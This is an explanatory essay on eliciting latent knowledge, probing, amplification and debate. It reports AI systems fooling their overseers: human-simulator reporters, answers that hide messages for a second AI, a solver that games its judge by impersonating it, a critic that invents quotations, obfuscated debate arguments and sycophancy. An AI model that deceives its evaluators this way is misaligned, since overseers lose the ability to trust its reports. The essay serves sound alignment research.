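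"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that holds a diamond. An AI runs the vault's many sensors and defenses in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. Its core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest. But some actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks perfect. More cameras would help for a while, but the search could find ways to fool those too, and the owner would have to keep adding more.

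Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They ask only for straightforward answers to clear-cut questions, such as whether a thief has taken the diamond, and not to borderline ones, such as whether carbon-14 counts as diamond.

### Two reporters with the same score

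The obvious way to train a reporter is to show people scenes simple enough that they can be sure what happened, and reward the reporter for matching their answers. The hope is that it will stay honest on scenes too complicated for people to judge.

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the person and the predictor both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a causal diagram like the one in Wentworth's model of an agent, with probabilities attached. The person's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net may have only a variable for each point in space that records what is there. The person's variable is still a function of the predictor's variables, because a program could search the points for the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault.

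A direct translator is a reporter that converts what the predictor has inferred into the person's variables. A human simulator ignores most of those inferences and works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video.

| Scene (invented example) | Can people label it reliably? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
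| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief leaves an empty pedestal in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | Yes | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a flawless recording | No | No | Yes |

Only the first three scenes can go into the training set, and the two reporters give the same answers on all of them, so the score doesn't favor the direct translator. If the people who label the scenes get 10 of 1,000 labels wrong in a predictable way, the score favors the human simulator, which matches all 1,000 labels while the direct translator matches only 990.

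### Strategies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that strategy produces a bad reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that this world is likely, because the researchers want a strategy that succeeds however the predictor turns out to work internally.

The builder's first improvement is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the scene herself. Suppose she could exploit any of a hundred software flaws, and she picks one that an observer doesn't consider. The observer will believe the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the scene wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. But the breaker can propose a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred flaws. This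 reporter answers every training question as well as the direct translator does, yet it still fails if the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder could then teach people more, using AI assistants that help them do science or argue over evidence in front of them, as in debate. Even if the assistants are perfectly trustworthy, the breaker can reply that gaining knowledge by training a network may take fewer resources than explaining that knowledge to people. A future network might predict how proteins fold using a fraction of the resources needed by one that can also produce explanations. A developer with a limited budget would then have a predictor with knowledge its human judges lack, and a reporter could perform well in training by simulating the best-informed judges the budget allows.

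The third improvement is imitative generalization, a search for notes that let people predict as well as the AI does. People would adopt the best Bayes net the search finds and use it to label scenes. The breaker replies that this net may not contain "diamond" or "robber", so people could use it to predict every pixel of the video without knowing whether the diamond was safe. This problem is called ontology mismatch, and none of the builder's ways of improving the labels solves it.

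Christiano and colleagues didn't think this solved the problem. They compared the situation to aliens handing over the code of a simulation that contains our world. Finding which parts of the code represent people and tables might take far less time than writing the code, and the right answer might be obvious once somebody found it, but they had no procedure for recognizing it. They also doubted that the problem would take its usual form, in which people think in terms of solid objects and the AI models atoms. They worried most about messy mismatches, where a person wouldn't recognize the AI's internal variables as concepts. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

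### Penalties and prize entries

If the two reporters give the same answers in training, a designer can still try to distinguish them by how they compute their answers. She adds a regularizer, a penalty on some feature of the reporter's computation, so that training favors the reporter with the lower penalty.

The effect of a complexity penalty, a natural choice here, depends on the size of the predictor. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, which has a fixed size. The direct translator needs only something like a dictionary between two sets of variables, but that dictionary grows with the predictor. Suppose a model of human reasoning takes a million numbers to write down. A dictionary for a small predictor might take ten thousand, so the penalty favors the translator. If the predictor represents the world in terms of quantum fields, with molecules and solid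 objects several steps away, the dictionary might take five million, so the penalty favors the human simulator.

Another penalty relies on the order of the predictor's computation, which must establish that a robber takes the diamond before it can establish what the camera will show afterward. A direct translator can stop reading the computation at the theft, but a human simulator has to read to the end in case a later clue reveals the theft. The designer therefore penalizes reporters that read far into the computation. The breaker's counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will take it is still undetermined. A reporter that stops as soon as either question is settled will therefore say that the diamond is safe.

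In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, invited other people to play the builder. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The prize-winning proposals had survived every counterexample listed so far, but the organizers then found new ones.

Sam Marks, for example, proposed that the reporter's answers shouldn't jump when the world changes only slightly. A robber might raise a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. He takes one second, then half a second on the next attempt, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator describes the last two attempts in almost the same way. The human simulator reports a theft on every attempt until the last, then reports none. To penalize such jumps, though, the designer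 has to know which situations are close together, and can only measure this by the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores its knowledge as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but greatly changes the world it describes.

The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI, for instance one that tries to guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help, but the reporter could also earn the reward by encoding information for the second AI in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Barring irrelevant questions removes this example, but tampering always leaves many relevant facts that the video doesn't determine, and the reporter could use questions about those instead.

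Others suggested training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, so that a reporter that starts out honest needs only small updates to stay honest. The Alignment Research Center noted that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for much the same reason. Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, different way of predicting the world. An honest reporter must then learn an entirely new translation into human terms all at once, and simulating a person may be the smaller update.

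These counterexamples show how a strategy could fail but don't establish how often it would, and Christiano and colleagues never claimed that they did. The group reported that Christiano gave perhaps even odds that a worst-case solution exists. Someone who thinks trained networks represent the world much as people do can accept all the counterexamples and still expect the simple strategy to work.

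### Reading truth from activations

Researchers can partly test that expectation. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, while producing its output, and a probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in them. If a probe could detect whether a statement is true, people could find out without relying on the model's answer.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a probe without using any labels. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The probe assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Their method, contrast-consistent search, adjusts the probe to make this sum small, averaged over the questions:

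[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first part of the loss penalizes a probe when its probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. The second part penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 and 0.8 has a loss of 1.13. The loss doesn't identify which answers are true, because a consistent probe that reverses every answer has the same loss. Burns and colleagues chose the version that was more accurate on the test questions.

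"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested a probe trained without labels on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of the data, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward particular answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The paper also tested whether putting wrongly answered questions before the real one would lead the models to answer wrongly. Most models weren't affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

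*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the logical form this result seemed to reveal in a model's knowledge isn't specific to knowledge. If h is any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question contains the letter q, then a probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gets a perfect score. The first part of the loss is [h − h]² = 0, and the second part is 0 because one of the two outputs is always 0. The proof doesn't establish that training would find such a probe, or that a simple probe could express h.

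Their experiments showed that training often finds the wrong feature. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews and asked whether each review was positive. The unsupervised probes dropped to chance on the reviews, and many of them learned to detect the random word instead. In another test they added a sentence giving the opinion of a character, Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion. They then made her opinion implicit by giving examples before each question in which Alice sorted texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave her wrong answers on company texts, though the simpler unsupervised methods mostly didn't.

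Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that in the explicit version, the probe might only have detected whether "positive" appeared twice. But they expected the general difficulty to persist. Representing what various people believe should help a network predict internet text, and one person's beliefs are about as consistent as the truth. One of the network's features may well represent what the human judge believes. A probe that found this feature would be a human simulator, even though it reads the model's internals.

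### Models trained to err on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested probes more fairly and allowed them labels. They trained 96 "quirky" models, one for each pairing of eight base models with twelve datasets. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice, and makes a particular kind of mistake if it contains Bob. In the addition dataset, a model prompted with Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 45 + 32 it accepts 87 and rejects 77.

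In the most demanding test, which resembles the vault problem, probes trained only on Alice's easy questions had to identify the right answers to Bob's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that follows Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method, which used labels and paired each question with both answers, recovered 75% of the gap between them, so it scored about 0.79. When the questions changed only from Alice's to Bob's, and not from easy to hard, it recovered 89%. A detector for unusual patterns in the activations, trained without any Bob prompts, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

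Contrast-consistent search did less well. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, and 15% when trained on all the questions together, which was its intended use.

This is the best evidence here for the optimists. The truth and the model's next answer always agreed in Alice's labels, so the probes could have learned to track either. In the middle layers of the networks, they mostly tracked the truth. But both the networks and the researchers have concepts for the facts in question, such as whether a sum is correct, and the errors came from light extra training of models that had already learned a great deal.

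Research since then has moved to other kinds of hidden knowledge and other tools. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training data or prompts, without saying the word. They recovered it both by examining the model's internals and by methods that don't look inside the model, so this secret was not well hidden. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, while related methods train a separate decoder to put activations into words. *MechELK* (2026) tests its method on Llama and Mistral models and counts an answer as a success if it matches the known truth.

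That last choice is hard to avoid, because a benchmark needs answers that somebody can check. But it means that a persona or decoder could score well either by translating the model's knowledge or by predicting what a well-informed person would say, since both give the same answers to questions that such a person can answer.

### What behavior alone can't settle

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the argument about the two reporters. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added variables for an agent's decisions and its reward. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent can see that variable when it decides. In the first example, an agent reads a weather report with three measurements and answers questions about the weather. The report doesn't include whether the sun shone, Y. The developers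 don't see Y either, so there is no arrow from Y to the reward, and they can't reward the agent for getting Y right.

An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y, and honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. An honest answer can be untruthful because the agent lacks information, as when a football referee follows a linesman's mistaken call. It can also be untruthful because the agent has a bad model of the world, as when a referee overrules his excellent linesmen because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes.

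The positive theorem gives conditions under which honest and truthful answers are the same. An agent is "robustly capable" if it acts optimally however the probabilities in its environment change. Earlier work by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that the closer an agent comes to this standard, the more accurate its causal model must be. Their result holds in almost all environments where the agent's decision doesn't affect the other things that determine its reward, and where the best decision depends on the probabilities. If the agent's observations are enough to determine Y, then at some level of capability it gives the right value a probability above one half. From then on its best guess is always right, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. A developer who could always check the truth could therefore reward honesty by rewarding true answers.

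Real developers can't always check whether an agent's answers are correct. Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that judges whether computer code is correct and an engineer who grades its judgments. Suppose she regularly overlooks one kind of bug. An agent that has learned this gets more reward by calling code with that bug correct, so every robustly capable agent will do so. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an "evaluation simulator", which is a human simulator whose evaluator need not be human.

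Now suppose that she makes no mistakes during training but would make some on trickier code outside the training set. The impossibility theorem covers this case. The honest agent and the evaluation simulator behave identically on every training example, so a training strategy that is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions may produce the simulator instead of the honest agent.

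The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that a strategy can't guarantee honesty if it considers nothing but behavior and has no preference among agents that behave well. It doesn't show that training will produce a simulator, or that no strategy can work. A regularizer is one such preference, and so is whatever led the probes of Mallen and colleagues to the truth in the middle layers. Developers lack an argument that such a preference favors honesty in the cases they can't check.

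The theorem also assumes no ontology mismatch, meaning that the agent's model and the real environment have the same variables, every variable has a name, and the developers and the agent use the same names. Friedl and colleagues state this as a limitation, and ask what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in its own model.

The assumption is useful for the pointers problem because it shows how much difficulty remains even when human concepts match the AI's variables. The agent in the code example has a variable for whether the code is correct and knows that the question is about it, but it can still learn to report what the engineer would believe instead. So a theory that guaranteed such a match would not be enough to get honest reports. Developers would also have to make the AI's answers depend on the right variable, which is the part of the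 pointers problem that concerns the AI's objective. Knowing where that variable is inside the AI would help a great deal, since a developer could then compare the reports with it, but the strategies that the theorem covers don't involve looking inside the AI.

### Telling the model who is judging

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues tried another way of favoring the better answer. They label each training example with a description of the evaluator who judged it, including her weaknesses. When they deploy the model, they describe an ideal evaluator instead. They hope the model has learned how answers depend on the evaluator and can extend this to one that did not appear in training.

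Harris and colleagues trained a small Llama model on political articles written from four points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. One version of the model saw the correct label for each article, one saw shuffled labels, and one saw none. With the new label "UNBIASED", the first scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.4% for the model with shuffled labels and 49.8% for the one without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, though it refused to answer more often. So the correct labels restored some of the even-handedness lost by training on slanted articles. Claude models produced both the training articles and the scores, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as only an indication of the direction of the effect.

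The other experiment tested sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user who is wrong. A small Qwen model saw one-digit sums with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. When the user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s represents how easily the evaluator is swayed. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the label gave the model its value. In deployment, the label described an evaluator with s = 0. The model then agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Results varied widely across the nine training runs, three of which failed to reduce the model's initial sycophancy.

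The reward scheme suggests a reason for caution. Whenever s was below 1, the model already earned more by correcting the user than by agreeing. The evaluator with s = 0 was new, but the best behavior for her was the same as for about half of the evaluators in training. The vault is harder because, in its hard scenes, no available evaluator rewards the truth.

The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar method among the prize entries. In that version, evaluators get more and more careful, each training label carries the number of the evaluator who gave it, and the developer then asks for the answer of an evaluator numbered far beyond the last one. The organizers worried that the simplest way to fit such data is to model the whole process that produced it, and that this model could behave badly when given a number the process would never produce. The owner of the vault has the same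 difficulty if she uses words instead of numbers. She can truthfully attach "this evaluator knows where the diamond is" to a training scene only if the evaluator does know, and in those scenes the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answer.

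## Iterated amplification and debate

The vault's owner can't train an honest reporter on scenes that she can't judge. Two proposals that Paul Christiano helped devise are meant to let a person judge more by giving her AI help. Neither requires anyone to find a variable inside an AI.

### Help from copies of an assistant

Iterated amplification repeats three steps:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones. Several copies of the current assistant answer these, and she combines their answers.
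2. Developers train a new assistant to give her combined answer directly.
3. Copies of the new assistant replace the old ones, and she moves on to harder questions.

Suppose the manager of the building with the boiler must decide whether to replace the pump that circulates hot water. She asks one copy how old the pump is, another what a new one costs, and another what a breakdown in January would cost. If she thinks about a question for 5 minutes and has five copies, each of which can do what she could do in 5 minutes, her combined answer contains 30 minutes of thinking. Assuming that training loses nothing, an assistant that learns to match it brings 30 minutes to each question. The next round then yields 5 + 5 × 30 = 155 minutes, and the one after that 780 minutes, or 13 hours.

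In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski distinguishes this training method from the ideal it approximates, which is the answer a person would give if she could consult other people who had the same kind of help. This ideal forms a tree of humans consulting humans, which researchers call HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

### Two debaters and a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for different answers, and training rewards the one a human judge picks as the winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

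*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a piece of software. One AI writes the code, and a second claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a library call, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check which version the company runs and doesn't have to read the code.

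If each claim splits into ten smaller ones and the debaters go down six levels, the full argument has a million smallest claims, and the judge checks one. Irving and his coauthors proved that this process lets a judge with limited time reach correct answers to problems far too large for her to check, assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Why the human stays the reference

All questions in amplification and arguments in debate are in human language. The manager applies her own concept of a failing pump, so nobody has to work out what corresponds to it in an AI's model.

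The argument is strongest for amplification, because its training target is what a person writes. An assistant can use any internal variables as long as it writes what that person would have written, and developers can always ask her for more examples of the kind the assistant will meet. Amplification is meant to produce the human simulator that makes reports about the vault unreliable. Wentworth exempted AI that purely imitates humans from the pointers problem for the same reason.

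Pure imitation also copies people's mistakes along with their judgment, and it is useful only for things people can already do. Amplification is meant to get past this limit by combining many imitations. Debate trains AIs to win with whatever information they have, rather than to imitate people. It therefore depends more on the judge, since training rewards any trick that fools her.

Demski links debate to Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that for anything bad an AI might propose, there is some objection people could understand. If that is true, a process that rewards AIs for finding objections should work well.

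### A pump that is about to fail

Suppose an AI has learned from recordings of thousands of pumps. It turns a minute of sound into a score using 2,000 features, none of which has a name or means much by itself. The manager's pump scores 0.93, and the AI predicts it will fail within a month. An experienced mechanic listens and hears nothing wrong.

A tree of humans would miss this, however many mechanics and metallurgists it contained, because none of them knows the pattern. So an assistant that matched the tree perfectly would tell the manager to keep the pump. She could give the tree the AI's 2,000 features and ask each person to do one multiplication. Every step would be small enough for a human, and the tree would return 0.93, but nobody would understand what the number meant.

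A track record could give the score meaning. If 900 of 1,000 earlier pumps with scores above 0.9 failed within a month, the tree can use the score as a doctor uses a blood test whose chemistry she doesn't understand. The knowledge then enters the tree as a single reading from an instrument that people have reason to trust, without anyone having split it into steps.

A debater could cite the same record. But suppose its opponent points out that only 20 of the 1,000 pumps were of this make, and that only 8 of those failed. The first debater can tell from the pattern that this pump resembles the 8 that failed and not the other 12, but the opponent can claim the opposite, and the judge has no way to choose between them. If she rejects claims that lack a mechanism, she rejects the true warning, but if she accepts unexplained patterns, any debater can claim to have noticed one.

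The pump example doesn't refute Armstrong's hypothesis, since anyone can understand the objection "this pump is about to fail". But the debater can't support it with anything the judge can check.

### Information that nobody can check

Christiano calls a fact accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right would also get it right, and inaccessible otherwise. What Alice will say next and what her bank statement shows are accessible, but what she is thinking probably isn't, and how much money she could spend may not be. Whether a pump will break tomorrow is accessible because people notice and record when pumps stop, but hidden damage to one of the pump's parts may not be.

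If the manager asks about a crack inside a sealed casing that nobody will ever open, the AI may have a good idea of the answer, because a crack would affect the sound. But no record can show that its scores track cracks. Christiano thinks people are often in this position with their own intuitions. Someone who feels that some code will be hard to maintain may only be able to say that such feelings have usually been right.

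For this reason, Christiano doubts that amplification or debate can be enough by itself. Sooner or later an AI will have knowledge that the tree never produces, and the assistants trained to match the tree won't have it either. He compares relying on such assistants to running a company entirely by experiments on easily measured quantities. The company would use up whatever it couldn't measure, such as customer goodwill or code quality, and lose to competitors with better judgment. He fears that people who rely on AIs limited to checkable facts would lose in the same way to AIs that use everything they know.

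The manager might accept an assistant that misses a few failing pumps but gives reasons she can follow. That could be a good choice for one building, though a worse one if her competitors use the AI with the unexplained score. People can also learn. Mechanics have invented words for the sounds they hear, and a large enough tree could study the recordings, isolate the pattern and name it. Christiano and colleagues grant all of this in their report on the vault. They object to the resources such learning would take, and that objection applies to the tree's research too.

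### Notes that carry a learned pattern

Christiano's imitative generalization tries to give people the pattern directly by searching for notes that help them predict well. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes explains it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labeled photographs stands on snow, but some in the new ones stand on grass. The labels fit two rules equally well, one that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf and the other that a husky is any picture with a lot of white at the bottom. People find the first rule far more plausible, so the search favors notes that contain it. People then use the notes to label the new photographs, and the AI learns from those labels, so it doesn't have to extend the rule to grass by itself.

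The pump's pattern won't fit easily into such notes. Barnes thinks it would take an extremely long text to put everything a vision model has learned into words, and she is even less sure how anyone would explain protein folding. She suggests instead that the notes include a neural network with written labels on its parts, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". A blind person could then sort photographs of dogs by reading which detectors had fired, without following a calculation pixel by pixel.

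So a person can use a part she doesn't understand if its output has a name she does understand. The pump network may have no such parts. The most accurate label for one of its parts might be "tends to come before a failure", which would let the manager predict failures but not answer any other question about the pump.

The labels also have to be right. Someone could label the snow detector "husky" and do just as well on the original photographs. Barnes relies on people to notice that this "husky detector" fires regardless of what the ears and fur look like, and to reject the label as implausible. That is a sensible check, but it is ontology identification by inspection, because people are comparing a human concept with a variable inside a network.

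### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate has another difficulty, even when every claim is in plain language. Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If it guesses, its opponent divides the chosen range into ten and again claims that none of the parts contains a factor. If one claim in ten is false at every level, the honest debater has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly six times in a row.

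Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020, after it came up unplanned in experiments on debate. The AI with the pump recordings is in much the same position. If its opponent argues that the pump is fine because the bearing, the seal, the shaft and the motor are all fine, the AI can detect that the argument is wrong but can't identify which claim is false.

### Betting against probabilities

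The protocol that Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2025 lets a debater express this kind of doubt. The prover, Alice, argues for an answer. The estimator, Bob, only gives probabilities. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob states how probable he thinks it is.
2. Alice bets that Bob's number is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into a few subclaims.
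3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities determines whether the original claim counts as true, which settles the bet.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and the debate repeats on it, for higher stakes.
5. In the last round, human judgment settles the bet.

If Alice bets that Bob's number p is too low, her payoff is the stake times (outcome − p), where the outcome is 1 if the claim counts as true and 0 if it doesn't. If she bets that p is too high, the sign reverses. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's.

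Suppose Alice claims that the pump is sound because its four parts are sound. Bob has learned the pattern in the recordings, so he gives her claim a probability of 0.1. He doesn't know which part is worn, so he gives a probability of 0.225 to each of the four cases in which exactly one part is worn. These probabilities are consistent, and Alice gains nothing on average by betting against the 0.1. She then has to pick a part, which Bob considers sound with probability 0.775. If she can't tell which part is worn either, the parts she picks across many such pumps will be sound about 77.5% of the time, so she gains nothing at this step. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have had to name the worn part, and he would have been right about one time in four.

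A debater can therefore use knowledge that has no name in this protocol, but mainly to argue against a claim. To establish that the pump will fail, Alice needs subclaims that lead down to something a person can judge, and her pattern doesn't supply them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol will reject some true claims and regard this as erring on the side of safety.

Their theorem has two parts. In a debate with d rounds after the opening, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least

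1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever Bob does. For any strategy that Alice might use, there is also a Bob who holds her expected payoff to at most

Pr(Alice's answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small error that Bob can shrink by computing more. An Alice who answers correctly 60% of the time can therefore expect at most 0.6 of the honest payoff, plus η. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice, as long as there are few subclaims. The bound on his computation contains a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

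The number ρ measures how fragile Alice's argument is. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and Alice claims that most do. At least a quarter of those positive studies would have to be flawed to overturn her claim, so ρ is 4. A claim that needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true has a ρ of 100. Training starts to get a useful signal after roughly ρᵈ debates, where d is the number of rounds. With six rounds, that is about 4,000 debates for ρ = 4 and a trillion for ρ = 100.

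An honest Alice's payoff depends on her having an argument with a low ρ and knowing the answer to every subclaim that might come up. The limit on a dishonest Alice requires neither. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in how the first version of the theorem defined fragility, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. Its proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it builds him with a procedure that needs the true answers. Nobody could run that procedure, so training would have to find him some other way.

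For the pointers problem, the theorem's important assumption is that human judgment at the bottom of the debate is the truth. If people's concepts don't fit the facts there, or people make systematic mistakes, the guarantee covers only what they would say, which may be false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an unsolved problem.

### What debate experiments have tested

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most recent experiment. The researchers recruited 507 people and wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. In the main test, people chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. A comparison group heard from a single AI adviser instead.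 By design, about half of each group began with a false belief about the topic.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With the single adviser, who argued for one statement whether or not it was true, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The gains from debate and from combining votes are real, but debate's 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

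Results were mixed with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while a small Gemma model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss the debates. When all the judges were copies of one model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it (25.8% versus 17.7% in panels of three). The pattern reversed when panels contained a mixture of models.

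*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate for training as well as judging. A Gemini model solved competition-style math problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions. Without debate, the solver learned to manipulate the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated it. About 90% of its answers did this by the time training was 30% complete. Adding a critic that received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and prevented the decline that otherwise came with further training. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

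Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words because, without a limit, it won nearly every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critic compensated for much of the judge's weakness.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions and judges whose assigned personas disagreed with the debater, and found that debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This is encouraging if a debater's beliefs are true, but the study couldn't test this because its questions were subjective.

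In many earlier experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Carro and colleagues summarize these results as favorable to debate, but report that without hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who simply answered the question.

None of these experiments tests knowledge that lacks a human description. A passage in a hidden text, a fact about mirror life and a skipped step in a calculation can all be put into words that the judge understands. The closest test is a side experiment by Kenton and colleagues. When they trained the critic with the correct answers, it learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong. When they rewarded it instead for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. So even in mathematics, where every step can be described, the critic learned to identify correct solutions more easily than it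 learned to convince the judge. A direct test could give the debaters a network like the one trained on pumps, let a judge without the network decide which pumps to replace, and count the failures a month later.

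## Natural latents: when two minds' concepts can be translated

An AI and a mechanic could make exactly the same predictions about a pump and still think about it in completely different terms. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized the idea that two models can agree on every testable prediction and have radically different internal structures. The two people who watched a loaded die were a small example, since one tracked its bias and the other tracked only correlations between rolls.

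In practice, people understand each other fairly well. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to single out one meaning among all the possible ones. So babies must mostly narrow down the candidate meanings before they hear the word. Trained networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognize. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that minds largely converge on similar concepts by default, but that nobody had a mathematical guarantee of this.

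Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis makes this convergence a general claim. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes it as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems should arrive at certain compact summaries of the information that matters for prediction. Temperature is a good candidate, because one number replaces the motions of countless molecules. If the hypothesis holds for the things people care about, then ontology identification is a search for something that exists.

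The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner objected that there are too many natural abstractions. For instance, the warmth of a room, the warmth people feel in it and the reading on its thermometer might all be natural, so knowing that a concept is natural wouldn't tell a designer which of the three she had found. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees: the more strongly efficient learning algorithms favor a concept, the more natural it is. This would rank the three concepts, but the one people mean might not come first.

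### Two agents and one environment

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned about the same environment. Alice could be a person and Bob an AI. They make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

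Their answer depends on two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if it accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other, so that they are independent for anyone who knows Λ:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ)

It satisfies redundancy if either part alone is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

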